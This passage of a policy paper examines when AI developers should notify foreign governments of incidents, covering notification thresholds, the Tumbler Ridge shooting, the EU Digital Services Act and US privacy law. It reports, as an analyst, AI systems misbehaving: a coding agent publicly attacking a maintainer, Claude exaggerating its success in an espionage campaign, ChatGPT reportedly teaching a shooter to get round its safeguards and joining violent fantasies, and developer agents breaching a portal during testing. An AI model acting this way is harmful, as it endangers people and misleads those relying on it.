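5. **Harm.** What kind of harm was it, and did it reach level 4 (severe) or 5 (catastrophic) on a five-level scale?
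6. **Spread.** Does containing the incident need coordination between countries?
7. **Irreversibility.** Will permanent damage in one country affect others?
8. **Near miss.** Did a narrowly averted event reveal a weakness that other systems or countries share?

An incident goes straight to "escalate", meaning governments need to coordinate a response, if it meets criterion 3 or if it both causes severe harm and spreads across borders. "Alert" means others should receive information or help, and "discard" means no international response is necessary. The team then took ten incidents through the process, asking at each step what evidence would have been available and when.

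| Result | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Escalate (5) | The 2025 espionage campaign that used Claude Code; sexualised deepfakes made with xAI's Grok; psychological harm to chatbot users; influence campaigns funded by Russian military intelligence; a Russian-linked network that planted propaganda in AI training data |
| Alert (2) | An exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents; a coding agent that publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work |
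| Discard (3) | An alleged ricin plot in India; AI systems that reportedly picked military targets for Israel; a school shooting by a user whose violent conversations OpenAI had already flagged |

The framework worked best on single, severe events in which AI had an obvious role, and less well on harm that builds up. Gomez and colleagues report that the deepfakes and the psychological harm escalated on severity once the assessors had grouped many small harms together, but that neither incident reached level 4 in any one category because the scale does not cover distress or humiliation well. Those two escalations therefore seem to depend more on the assessors' judgment than on the scale. The espionage campaign escalated immediately, although criterion 3 does not list cyberattacks among its conditions.

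The three discarded cases look the most instructive. In the ricin case nobody had confirmed that AI was involved, the targeting systems fell under a military exclusion, and the school shooting failed on causation. All three appear to have been ruled out in the first two steps, before the severity of the harm was considered.

This evidence is much weaker than the evidence for the IHR. The people who designed the framework also applied it, the sample was small, and no outside panel determined which answers were right. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that other assessors might have judged differently and suggest exercises with a wider range of participants.

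### Waiting for harm, and counting events one by one

The exercise was also meant to find faults in existing law, two of which matter most for notifying other countries. One is that many triggers require confirmed harm. Under California's SB 53, the theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. The developer can see the theft but not what the thief then does on other people's computers, and those who could assess the harm there don't know about the theft.

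Gomez and colleagues argue for notice before harm occurs when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely if nobody acts, and no single party can see both the risk and its result. Criterion 3 applies that reasoning to three kinds of event, as the IHR applies it to a case of smallpox. Criterion 3 would probably also have covered the Hugging Face breach, which American law arguably did not.

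The other fault is judging each event separately. At the peak, Grok's users were producing about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour. One image might score 2 or 3 for severity, so a rule applied to one image at a time would never require notification. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which covers computer failures in finance, requires firms to add up incidents that share a root cause. SB 53 has no such provision. The gap is worse across borders, since an attacker who spreads small break-ins over ten countries can stay below the threshold in each.

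Events can be added up only if somebody holds the data on them. Gomez and Machado note in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* that some influence campaigns left no signal in any developer's systems. Intelligence agencies and journalists found those campaigns, and a duty on developers would not have helped.

### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT account, and human reviewers considered whether the user had broken the rules and whether to refer the account to the police. OpenAI banned the user but made no referral. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, later explained that "we did not identify credible and imminent planning that met our threshold".

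On 10 February 2026 the user, who was 18, shot dead eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at the secondary school, and then killed herself. The next day OpenAI staff attended a previously arranged meeting with provincial officials and did not mention the account. A day later the company asked the province for contact details for the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), according to The Canadian Press' *No mention of concerns from OpenAI day after Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

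The Wall Street Journal then reported that employees had considered alerting the authorities months earlier, after the automated review picked up scenarios of gun violence. The RCMP confirmed that OpenAI had contacted its investigators only after the attack (The Canadian Press, *OpenAI contacted RCMP about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account after attack*, 2026). Once the shooter's name was public, OpenAI also discovered that she had opened a second account, which its system for spotting banned users had missed.

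Canadian ministers called the company in, and on 26 February O'Leary wrote to Evan Solomon, the minister for AI. Her letter describes a lower threshold. Reviewers now recognise that a user may pose an imminent risk without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack in ChatGPT, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. She wrote that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account to the police under the new criteria. The company also promised a direct point of contact with Canadian police, better detection of returning users, and periodic checks on the thresholds its automated systems use.

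O'Leary dates the work on the new criteria to "several months" before the letter. She does not say whether anyone rechecked accounts that reviewers had decided not to refer under the old criteria. The IHR flowchart requires a state that does not notify to reassess as it learns more. A developer's rule could similarly require it to recheck past decisions whenever it loosens its threshold, though this would mean rereading some old files.

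In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized in a letter, writing that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement" (Global News, *OpenAI CEO apologizes to Tumbler Ridge for not alerting police*, 2026). In June, the federal government introduced Bill C-34, which would require chatbot companies to act responsibly and to have crisis protocols for self-harm, suicide and violence. Advocates told The Canadian Press that the bill was a good start but needed more work (*Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’*, 2026).

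British Columbia sued OpenAI in a federal court in San Francisco in September. The province's central allegation is that OpenAI's reviewers recommended telling the RCMP and that the company's leaders refused. "One telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy," the province argues in its filing. No court has tested either claim. Weichel (2026) reports in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* that the company declined to give the province the shooter's conversations. In October OpenAI also challenged an order from the province's privacy commissioner to produce documents, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order* (2026).

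In September, a journalist published extracts from some of the conversations anyway. According to *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises 'serious questions' about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026), they show that ChatGPT taught the shooter how to get round its safeguards. British Columbia's attorney general asked Ottawa to change the Criminal Code to make companies accountable for their AI. By late November, there was a further allegation that ChatGPT had advised the shooter on assembling and using 3D-printed weapons accessories, and had joined in violent fantasies over the months before the attack (Joveski, 2026, *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons*).

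This is almost certainly the school shooting that Gomez and colleagues discarded. They do not name the town, but they describe a user whose violent conversations OpenAI's systems flagged, who later attacked a school, and whose case OpenAI allegedly kept from the authorities. They discarded it because AI was "a potential detection channel, not in the causal chain", which was a fair reading in the spring. If the later reports are right that the chatbot helped, the case would pass the first step. It would still be hard to escalate, because containing the attack needed no coordination between countries.

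The result makes sense for the framework's purpose, which is to decide when governments should mount a joint response, because Canada needed only a phone call. But if a legislator copied the framework into a duty to notify, the duty would not cover Tumbler Ridge unless a court or a journalist first showed that the model had contributed. The IHR applies to outbreaks whether they are natural or deliberate. A duty on developers could likewise be based on what the company knows about a threat to people, with the model's share of the blame determined later.

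### Choosing a threshold

A high threshold, such as SB 53's more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, is easy to apply and hard to dispute afterwards. But Tumbler Ridge, with eight victims, would not have met it even after the attack. Such a threshold also can't trigger a notification before the harm happens, and on the day OpenAI banned the account there were no casualties yet. Lower thresholds based on things a company can count quickly work better. DORA's include 100,000 affected clients, 24 hours of disruption and effects in two or more member states. A developer can count stolen credentials, targets and countries in much the same way, often on the first day.

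Notification is faster still when a company must always notify certain listed events. The duty applies even if no harm has occurred, and there is little to argue about, so the company's lawyers have less room to delay. But a list covers only what its drafters thought of. Earlier versions of the IHR named particular diseases, and the 2005 revision widened the duty to any event that might become an international emergency.

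Case-by-case judgment can catch events that no one foresaw, but it leads to inconsistent decisions. In Haustein and colleagues' survey, trained officials with a written test split almost evenly on the harder events, and a company judging its own product has more reason than they do to decide against notifying. The wording of the test also matters. OpenAI's old threshold required planning that was both credible and imminent, so doubt on either point was enough to stop a referral. Under the IHR, a yes to any two of four questions is enough to require notification, so an official who is unsure about one question can still notify based on the others.

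Lower thresholds bring more false alarms, especially when real cases are rare. In Edelstein and colleagues' sample, about one event in four was of real concern. Suppose instead that a developer's classifiers flag 100,000 conversations, and 100 of them come from people who will do serious harm. A test with the same error rates as Annex 2 would catch about 96 of the 100, but it would also send around 62,000 notices about the other conversations, or roughly 650 false alarms for each real case. To produce only one false alarm per real case, the test would have to clear 99.9% of the harmless conversations, compared with the 38% of harmless events that Annex 2 cleared.

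These numbers are invented, but the scale is realistic for conversations about violence or distress. OpenAI estimates that about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. No police force could use reports on all of them, and reporting them would also raise privacy objections. Gomez and colleagues suggest handling this kind of harm the way banks handle fraud losses, by agreeing on a normal rate and reporting when it jumps.

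Break-ins are different. Anthropic's 832 bans for cyber abuse in a year come to about 16 a week, so even a notice for every ban, spread over the countries concerned, would not overwhelm anyone. A mistaken warning also does much less harm when it makes a hospital spend a morning resetting its passwords unnecessarily than when it sends armed police to a family's door because of a short story.

A single threshold for all misuse looks like a mistake. For computer intrusions, a short list of events that must always be notified makes sense, along with a test that requires notification of any other event meeting at least two of four criteria. Threats of violence by individuals need human review first, and then a test that does not require a named target and date. If the reviewers recommend a referral, a rule could require anyone who overrules them to record the reason.

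### The eleven hospitals under both tests

In the invented hospital case, one account broke into 11 hospitals in states Y and Z and obtained patients' passwords. The IHR questions need some adapting because they concern disease and are written for governments, but they fit reasonably well if the developer takes the official's place.

The seriousness of the impact is debatable, since nobody has been hurt but whoever holds the passwords could cancel appointments or read records. So is whether the event is unusual, because AI-assisted break-ins have become common by 2026. The answer on international spread is clearly yes, because the operation has already reached two countries and the account could have gone on to a third. The question about travel and trade restrictions has no obvious equivalent. The developer therefore needs a yes on seriousness or unusualness for the event to be notifiable,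 and those are the two questions that officials answer least reliably. Most assessors would probably answer yes to at least one, but a law that listed "unauthorised access to a hospital" among its always-notified events would make that judgement unnecessary.

Under the eight-step framework, the case clearly meets the causation test and no exclusion applies. It does not meet the listed conditions for immediate escalation, although the espionage campaign did. Step 4 is the most useful here because it combines 11 small breaches by one culprit into a single event. The harm would probably still fall short of level 4. The Moltbook database exposed about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens, but scored only 2 or 3 for actual harm. The hospital breaches would therefore count as a cross-border incident of moderate severity, which the framework classifies as an alert.

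An alert calls for sharing information, which is what Y and Z need, but Gomez and colleagues set no deadline for it. If the IHR time limits were added, the developer would have 48 hours to assess the logs and another 24 to send its notices, and whoever holds the 40,000 passwords could use them during those three days.

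## Deciding which governments to tell

A developer that decides to send a notice must choose which governments receive it. A single event can involve several countries in different ways. Some countries' connection to the event is too weak to justify a notice, and some governments would use a notice to do further harm.

### Four possible tests

A developer could choose which government to tell based on where the victim is, where the attacked computers are, where the user is, or whose citizens are harmed. These criteria usually lead to the same country for a shooting in a small town, but often to different countries for a computer break-in, because a clinic, for example, may keep its records on rented servers abroad and treat patients from several countries.

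| Test | The eleven hospitals | The Medicare portal | The 2025 espionage campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the victim is | Y and Z | Australia | The home countries of about thirty targets |
| Where the attacked computers are | Y and Z, or wherever the hospitals rent servers | Australia, or wherever the portal's servers are | Wherever the targets keep their data |
| Where the user is | X, going by the registration alone | No user, because OpenAI's own agents did it | China, in Anthropic's assessment |
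| Whose citizens suffer | Every country with a citizen among the 40,000 patients | Mainly Australia | Hard to say, because the targets were organisations |

Each test leads to a government that can do something different. The government where the victim is can warn the victim and help with repairs. The country that houses the servers can preserve evidence on them, and the police where the user lives can make an arrest. A government whose citizens were harmed abroad can help their families but can seldom stop the attack. If the notice is meant to prevent further harm, the developer should give priority to the government where the victim is.

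### Article 18 of the Digital Services Act

EU law already combines three of these tests. Article 18 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) applies when a hosting provider learns something that makes it suspect that a crime threatening a person's life or safety has happened, is happening or is likely to happen. The provider must "promptly inform" the police or judicial authorities of "the Member State or Member States concerned" and give them all the relevant information it has.

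Prighter's *Notification of suspicions of criminal offences* reproduces the article's definition, under which a member state is concerned if the suspected crime happens there, or if the suspected offender or victim lives or is located there, regardless of citizenship. One crime can therefore concern three states.

The article also covers cases where the location is unclear. A provider that "cannot identify with reasonable certainty" which member state is concerned must still inform the police in the member state where it is established or has its legal representative, or Europol, the EU's police agency, or both.

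Germany's federal criminal police (BKA) ask providers in their *FAQs* for at least the facts of the suspected crime and when they occurred, the user's account details and, if available, the IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection). Providers sort each case under terrorism, hate crime, sexual offences against children, human trafficking, violence or "other". Suicide is not a crime in Germany, so Article 18 does not require a notice about it there, though the BKA will accept one.

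Companies find the rule hard to apply. Between November 2025 and January 2026, the European Commission asked for views on it, including on how to identify the state concerned. The software industry association BSA replied in *Targeted consultation Article 18 DSA* (2026) that providers may lack the information they need to evaluate jurisdiction. It also objected that an open-ended list of crimes requires companies to learn the criminal law of all 27 member states, and warned of over-reporting. BSA left blank the question asking for good practice in identifying the right state. The Commission published its *Factual Summary Report on the targeted consultation on the notification of suspicions* (2026) in March.

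As a model for a worldwide duty, Article 18 has two larger limits. It covers only the EU, so a threat to people in Kenya creates no duty to tell Kenya. It also makes no exception for governments that might misuse the information. That omission is easier to defend within the EU, where member states share courts and data-protection law, than in a worldwide rule.

### Whether it reaches AI chat services

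Article 18 binds "hosting services", which store users' information at their request. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) argue in *Between search and platform* that ChatGPT fits this definition because it stores what users type and the customised versions of the chatbot they build. They also argue that search engines are hosting services, though they acknowledge that scholars have reached no consensus on how to classify search engines.

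Kaun (2026), in *How the EU Can Stop AI Chatbots from Aiding Violent Attacks*, agrees that the definition neatly fits chatbots, but says current rules leave them in a grey zone between the AI Act, which regulates models, and the Digital Services Act, which regulates platforms. Kaun works for the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), which campaigns for tighter rules.

OpenAI's reporting supports the wider reading. Its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* lists ChatGPT among the services it covers and describes how the company handles complaints under Article 16, which applies to hosting services. A company that accepts that Article 16 applies to its chatbot would struggle to argue that Article 18 does not. The letter does not mention Article 18, however, so it does not show whether OpenAI has ever sent a notice under it.

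On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine". According to Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, the designation brings stricter duties from January 2027, but it is based on the search function, and it is still unclear whether the Commission will ever designate the chat function separately. Article 18 of the DSA applies to hosting services of every size, so whether the chat function counts as a hosting service matters more than whether the Commission designates it.

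Article 18 is best read as already covering a chat service that saves its users' conversations, although no court has settled this. Whether it applies is less clear when a business calls a model from its own software, because the developer may keep a log only for its own abuse checks. The article is a poor fit for an escaped agent, because nobody asked the developer to store anything. Many break-ins also fall outside it because they threaten data but not anyone's life or safety.

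### The states of the dead in aviation

Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation, governs accident investigations and gives a separate role to governments whose only connection to an accident is that their citizens were on board. The state where the aircraft crashed normally leads the investigation. The states where the aircraft was registered, designed and built, and where its operator is based, also have a formal part in it.

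Paragraph 5.27 of *Annex 13* (2024), issued by the UN's aviation agency, ICAO, also covers any state with a special interest in an accident because its citizens died or were seriously injured. Such a state may appoint an expert, who can visit the scene, see the factual information that the investigating state releases and receive the final report, according to Uniting Aviation's *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13*. These rights are narrower than those of the states that made or operated the aircraft.

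They exist mostly for humane reasons. A 2008 ICAO working paper proposed strengthening the paragraph so that governments could tell victims' families how the investigation was going. According to ICAO training slides, the expert need not be an investigator and was probably a pathologist in the past. ICAO's auditors ask each state whether it has procedures for sending an expert.

An AI reporting duty could treat citizenship as the aviation rules do, as a reason for a government to receive information later but not the first warning. Airlines have passenger lists, but a developer looking at stolen hospital logins usually can't tell which patients are foreigners and shouldn't search their records to find out. The state where the hospital is located can do so once the emergency is over. The aviation rules also suggest a role for the developer's home state, which resembles the state that designed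 the aircraft. The home state needs the facts even if none of its own people were hurt, because it supervises the company that may have to fix the product.

### Proxies, false addresses and confidence

The user's location is the least reliable of the four facts. A proxy is a computer that relays someone's traffic, so the service they connect to receives the proxy's address instead of theirs. Commercial VPNs (virtual private networks) do the same. CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* describes a test of OpenAI's complaints system for EU users, in which researchers posed as a 13-year-old girl from Dublin and used a VPN to place the account in Ireland. An attacker could use the same method to mislead a developer into alerting the Irish police.

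Users can enter false registration details. Payment cards and phone numbers are harder to invent, but criminals steal both. A user's language and working hours can help investigators, but many countries share a language or a time zone, and an attacker can fake both. A wrong attribution can send police to the home of someone whose infected computer relayed the traffic, or lead a government to blame a neighbour for an attack that came from somewhere else.

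Evidence about victims is usually stronger than evidence about attackers because the attacker needs to reach the real target. The logs may contain a hospital's name, the address of its login page and the time the password worked. But the model may have exaggerated its success, as Claude did in the espionage campaign, and a server's address may lead to a hosting company in another country. An investigator can often resolve both doubts by finding out who runs the system and asking them whether it recorded a login at that time.

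A notice needs to state the developer's confidence in each claim separately: who the victims are, whether the attacker got in, where the user is and who is behind the attack. Article 18's "reasonable certainty" is a sensible standard for choosing the victim's state, and a developer could accept less certainty for a bare warning, since a mistaken one would do a hospital little harm. If the evidence leaves two countries equally likely, the developer can tell both. Before naming a user to the police, the developer should have strong evidence of what the person did and at least two independent signs of where that person is. Few warnings need to name a government as the attacker, and leaving the name out avoids a diplomatic quarrel over the least certain claim.

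### When the government is the danger

In April 2004, Shi Tao, a Chinese newspaper editor, emailed notes of an editorial meeting to an organisation in New York. A year later a Chinese court sentenced him to ten years in prison for disclosing state secrets. The court relied partly on Yahoo customer information that linked an IP address, at a particular time, to Shi's workplace, according to *Yahoo! Cited in Court Decision as Providing Evidence* (2005) by the CECC, a US commission that monitors human rights in China.

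State security officers had that information on 22 April, two days after the time the court recorded. According to Hong Kong's Administrative Appeals Board, which heard a challenge to the privacy commissioner's findings on the case, Yahoo's Hong Kong company confirmed the date but maintained that it had played no role itself. The commissioner had opened an inquiry on his own initiative in October 2005, and his office (PCPD, 2007) described public concern about companies that disclose personal data to obey a foreign authority's lawful order.

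The order has since become public. The Dui Hua Foundation (2007), an American group that works on behalf of prisoners in China, believes it is authentic and describes it as essentially a standard search warrant addressed to Yahoo's Beijing office. The group thought it raised new questions about how much Yahoo knew about the investigation. Human Rights Watch's *Race to the Bottom* lists four government critics, including Shi, whom Chinese courts convicted after Yahoo handed over their data.

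Yahoo was answering a demand, whereas a developer that sends a notice is volunteering information. The developer therefore can't claim that the law forced it to speak, but it can choose what to include. The case also shows that a hostile government needs little information to trace a user, since one IP address and one time led to a newspaper office. The German police ask for both, plus an account name, in an Article 18 notice. Careful criminals hide behind proxies, so a notice with these details may reveal little about them and a great deal about an ordinary user who took no precautions.

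A government may also be behind the attack. In the 2025 espionage campaign, a strict rule to notify the user's state would have sent a warning to China, the suspected sponsor. Notifying the victim's state can be just as bad. When a government uses a model to watch dissidents at home, the victims' own state is the attacker, and the dissidents are the only people in the country who should be told.

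A third danger is that a notice could reach a suspect through a corrupt or careless official, even if the government as a whole means no harm. Police in another country may be watching an account to find the people behind it, and the developer may not know about the inquiry. If it does know, it has a good reason to withhold details of the user, but only a weak reason to keep the victims waiting.

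Treaties that require states to share information can include human-rights limits. The International Health Regulations have had them since 2005. Article 3 requires states to carry out the regulations with full respect for people's dignity and rights, and Article 45 protects the confidentiality of personal data. Forman, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2025) explain in *How Did Human Rights Fare in Amendments to the International Health Regulations?* that these limits draw on the Siracusa Principles of 1984, which require a restriction on rights to meet a pressing need, have a basis in law, be proportionate and use the least restrictive means.

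But Forman and colleagues also find that governments violated rights widely while carrying out the regulations during COVID-19. When states later renegotiated the text, India proposed replacing the reference to dignity and human rights with other principles, and a review committee warned against it. A recipient's promise to behave well is therefore weak protection for a user or a patient. Leaving the person's name out of the notice protects them better, because the recipient then has no name to misuse.

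### The objection to volunteering conversations

After the shooting at Tumbler Ridge, Canadians debated whether AI companies should routinely report violent conversations to the police. The legal scholar Michael Geist opposed requiring this. He warned that users could face "police investigations or worse" if the reporting standard is too low. Technology companies also handle almost everything people write, so a rule for chatbots would presumably spread to emails, text messages and stored documents. In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, Geist (2026) wants companies to publish their standards for escalating a case and yearly totals of what they disclose to governments. JCCF (2026), a Canadian legal advocacy group, objects more broadly that such proposals risk bringing private use of AI under state surveillance.

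In September 2026 a woman wrote to Claude that she would attack a sheriff's office with a gun. Anthropic detected the messages and alerted the authorities, and police in Florida arrested her on a charge of making written threats. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (Cheon, Joo and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this arrest with the Tumbler Ridge shooting, before which OpenAI did not alert the authorities. Nobody knows whether the woman would have acted, and neither case shows that one policy is right for all conversations.

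Cheon and colleagues propose eight criteria, which they draw largely from US rules on when doctors, therapists and email providers may break a confidence:

1. The harm would be serious, meaning to someone's life or physical safety.
2. It is about to happen.
3. The person, place or group at risk is identifiable.
4. A human decides on the basis of facts in the conversation, and the company has published the factors that count.
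5. The recipient suits the risk, so that self-harm goes to crisis services and not the police.
6. The company sends only the information that is necessary.
7. The state separately controls any use of the conversation to punish its author.
8. The company explains the process in advance and tells the user about the referral afterwards.

Seriousness, human judgment, minimal information and an advance explanation are essential conditions. Imminence and an identifiable target can be waived if someone is plainly preparing an attack, for example by obtaining a weapon, and a human reviewer has confirmed the intent. Telling the user afterwards is recommended but not required.

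The researchers then read 27 public documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI. Only OpenAI narrowed referrals to imminent risks to life or safety, and it still reserved a much broader power in its privacy policy to share information with governments. None of the six companies disclosed which facts decide a referral, promised to tell the user afterwards, or stated that its criteria vary with the user's country.

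The last finding is the most worrying for cross-border cases. A Canadian and a citizen of Z who write the same angry fantasy about a police station may face very different consequences, and none of the published rules takes account of this. The eight criteria do not either. Criterion 5 matches the recipient to the type of risk but does not require the company to ask how the receiving police treat the people they arrest.

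Notices to governments can also harm people who are never mentioned in them. Research that Cheon and colleagues cite found that after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of US surveillance, readers viewed fewer Wikipedia articles on privacy-sensitive subjects, and people searched less for terms they thought might attract the government's attention. Users who fear the police may likewise stop telling a chatbot about violent thoughts when they need help. This inference is reasonable, but the evidence concerns government surveillance, and nobody has yet measured the effect of referrals by AI companies. BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy* reports that OpenAI has a similar worry, that "overenforcement" can distress young people and their families.

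Those who want immediate regulation of chatbots reply that restraint also harms people. Owen and Hayes, in *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, emphasise that OpenAI's systems had flagged the shooter's conversations several times. Geist concedes that, in hindsight, a report would have been better. Another reply is that the company had already read the conversations. Cheon and colleagues note that detection and human review had both worked, so the issue was the threshold for a referral, not whether OpenAI should monitor its users.

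The civil-liberties argument is persuasive for conversations in which nobody has yet acted, but much weaker for break-ins. A developer can tell a hospital that an intruder used a certain account on a certain night without quoting anything the intruder typed. The patients' privacy matters too, and if the developer keeps quiet, the intruder still has their records.

### Narrowing the notice

A developer that has doubts about a government can usually send it less information, or send the information to someone else, instead of saying nothing.

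Telling the victim directly is the fastest option and works even when the government is the attacker. But a small hospital, for example, may mistake the message for a scam or have no one who can act on it, and it won't know that other hospitals have the same problem. If the hospital is state-run, the government will find out anyway.

A technical body such as a CERT can see the pattern, reach victims the developer doesn't know and advise on repairs. It needs to know which machines are at risk but seldom who uses them. It is therefore usually a better recipient than the police, although a CERT may be part of a security ministry that can read the reports it receives.

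Removing identities from a notice protects people no matter which office reads it. Cheon and colleagues would have companies send only relevant excerpts and necessary identifying details, and leave the police to seek more through legal process. For a break-in, the first notice can usually omit the user's identity. This slows an arrest, however, and if the user is about to hurt someone, the police need the name at once. Removing names also doesn't always hide a person's identity, since the address and time in Shi's case identified Shi without a name.

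Delay helps an active investigation but leaves victims at risk, because the attacker still has their passwords. If a law allows delay, the delay should cover only details about the suspect and end on a fixed date unless someone renews it in writing.

A developer is justified in telling a government nothing when there is good evidence that the government is the attacker, or that even a warning without details would expose someone to persecution. The developer should still warn the victim through a channel the government doesn't control.

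### Who should decide

The developer has the logs and can act within hours, but few companies have staff who know how the police behave in 190 countries. It also has a commercial interest in avoiding quarrels with governments that could fine it. Its home government has embassies and human-rights reports, but it also has foreign-policy interests, and might withhold a warning from a rival or share one with an ally as a favour. A fixed statutory list of trusted states would be predictable, but it would go out of date after a coup and offend countries left off it.

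Circumstantial evidence suggests that developers favour allies and large markets when they choose which governments to tell. When Anthropic promised in a 2025 policy to notify a government, it named only the United States. OpenAI gave Canadian police a direct point of contact only after Canada's ministers had summoned the company. A poorer country where a developer has no office, and which has no leverage over its sales, would find it harder to get the same attention.

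Such countries also have less influence over the rules. Schwab and colleagues note that eleven states outside the Council of Europe helped to negotiate its 2024 treaty on AI. Five were Latin American and the rest were high-income countries, with none from Africa. This does not prove that developers neglect African victims, since a company may send few notices to a country simply because it has few users there or because attackers seldom target it. No developer publishes its notices by country, so outsiders can't tell neglect from a shortage of incidents. The yearly totals that Geist recommends could begin to settle the question if they were broken down by country, with small numbers grouped to protect victims.

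A law could require a developer to warn every state where it has identified victims, unless it gives a written reason, from a short list in the law, to narrow or withhold the warning. The developer would also need a written reason to include anyone's identity. An independent reviewer could read these reasons afterwards, since reviewing them first would delay warnings by days. The developer would still make the urgent decision, but a company that kept quiet because a country was unimportant to its business would have to give the reviewer a false reason and defend it.

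### States Y and Z

If the affected states are those where the victims are, then in the invented hospital case Y and Z are affected, but X, the country listed in the account's registration, is not. If Y were in the EU, Article 18 would apply only if the break-ins threatened someone's life or safety, for instance by letting the intruder cancel urgent operations.

Y's CERT should get the fullest notice: the names of the eight hospitals, the accounts the intruder used, the times of access and the method. It does not need the 40,000 patients' logins. The developer can send each hospital the list of its own affected accounts, so that no single office holds them all. If some of the patients are citizens of another country, Y can tell that country later, much as a state investigating an accident informs the governments of passengers who died.

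Z has no CERT, and its police use personal data against critics, so the developer should contact the three hospitals first. Each hospital needs to know which of its own accounts to lock, but not which accounts are affected at the other two. If the state owns the hospitals, the government can already get their patients' details, but the developer should still avoid giving it more data or handing the police a list of passwords.

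The government of Z still has a claim to know that someone is attacking its hospitals, because another hospital may be attacked next. The developer can tell the health ministry that three hospitals have been broken into, describe the method and explain how to fix the weakness, without naming a patient or the suspected user. It should record why it gave Z less information than Y.

The developer should not notify X yet. An address typed into a form is too little evidence to send police to someone's home, and the account holder may work for X's own government. The developer should preserve the account's records and can reconsider if payment data and network traffic later place the user in X.

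## What the law lets a developer disclose abroad

In the United States, privacy law mostly does not forbid a developer from warning foreign governments, though its own lawyers may say it does. No general American statute stops a company from telling a foreign government that someone is attacking a hospital in that country. One statute restricts what the company may reveal of its users' conversations. Another protects companies that share technical warnings but does not cover sharing with foreign governments. European law mainly restricts what a notice may say about identifiable people.

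### Whether the Stored Communications Act covers chatbots

Congress passed the Stored Communications Act in 1986 to limit when companies may hand over their customers' messages. It applies to two kinds of service offered to the public, neither of which was defined with chatbots in mind. An "electronic communication service" lets people send and receive messages, and a "remote computing service" stores or processes data for customers.

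Most lawyers who have written about whether the Stored Communications Act covers chatbots think it does. Pell and Salgado (2026), who argue in *Installing a Content Patch in the Stored Communications Act* for replacing the Act's patchwork of rules with a single warrant requirement, count a prompt as the contents of a communication even if no second person receives it. Pfefferkorn (2026), in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, adds that courts have treated traffic between a browser and a website as electronic communication for over 20 years. On this view, the Act protects the model's answers as well as the prompts. A Homeland Security agent who sought a warrant for ChatGPT data also relied on the Act, though Pfefferkorn concedes that the agent may have copied the wording from a template.

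In a 2024 murder case, however, a California appeal court held that Meta and Snap fall outside the Act because they can access and use their customers' information for their own business. An AI company that trains models on its users' conversations might make the same argument. The digital-rights group EFF urged the California Supreme Court to overrule the decision, warning that it would let companies voluntarily share users' messages with others. Even if the decision stands, a state court's reading of a federal statute does not bind federal courts, so a developer would be rash to rely on it.

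### Conversations and account records

The Stored Communications Act treats the contents of a conversation differently from records about the account, such as the user's name, payment details, login times and IP address. Unless an exception applies, Section 2702 (reproduced by FindLaw) forbids a provider from knowingly disclosing contents to "any person or entity", which includes foreign ministries and hospitals.

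The ban on disclosing records is narrower. It covers only disclosure to a "governmental entity", which FindLaw's *18 U.S.C. § 2711* limits to federal, state and local bodies in the United States. Another clause lets providers give records to anyone who is not a governmental entity. Read literally, the Act lets a developer volunteer a user's name to police in Ottawa at any time, but to police in Chicago only in an emergency or under another exception.

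The literal reading, under which providers may give records to foreign governments, is the better one. A lawyer could object that in 2018 Congress added a clause letting providers give records to a foreign government that holds a certain kind of order, which would be pointless if they could already do so. But American companies were giving records directly to foreign police before 2018, and Congress may only have wanted to remove doubt. A cautious developer would still get legal advice on this before an emergency.

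The Act doesn't apply when the developer's own agents cause the incident during testing, because there is no customer whose messages it could protect. It therefore can't explain the delay over the Medicare portal.

### The emergency exception

A provider may disclose the contents of communications without a warrant if it believes in good faith that there is "an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury to any person". The person in danger can be anywhere, but the recipient must be a governmental entity, which means an American one. A developer that sees a user in Canada preparing a shooting can send the conversation to the FBI straight away, but this exception does not let it send the same conversation to the RCMP.

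Three other exceptions might help:

- **Consent.** The sender or the intended recipient of a message can agree to its disclosure. Developers' privacy policies usually reserve a power to share data with authorities, but a court may not accept that a user who clicked through the terms agreed to a report to foreign police.
- **Self-protection.** A provider may make disclosures that are necessary to protect its own rights or property. This fits an attack on the developer better than an attack on a hospital.
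- **Accidental discovery.** A provider may give a "law enforcement agency" contents that it obtained inadvertently and that seem to concern a crime. The clause does not say that the agency must be American. But a company that scans conversations for misuse does not find them inadvertently.

The emergency exception has a lower threshold than some companies' rules. It requires only a good-faith belief that the disclosure can't wait, and it does not mention imminence or require a named target. OpenAI applied its own, stricter test in the Tumbler Ridge case.

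Under the literal reading, OpenAI could have given the RCMP the shooter's name. Explaining why it was sharing the name would have been harder, because the Act's definition of contents, which Pfefferkorn quotes, includes information about the "substance, purport, or meaning" of a message. Saying that a user described shooting people reveals the substance of what she wrote. The legally safe course was to send the explanation to the FBI and ask it to alert Canada. Congress could make that step unnecessary by adding foreign authorities to the emergency exception, perhaps only those of countries that meet set human-rights standards.

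### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015

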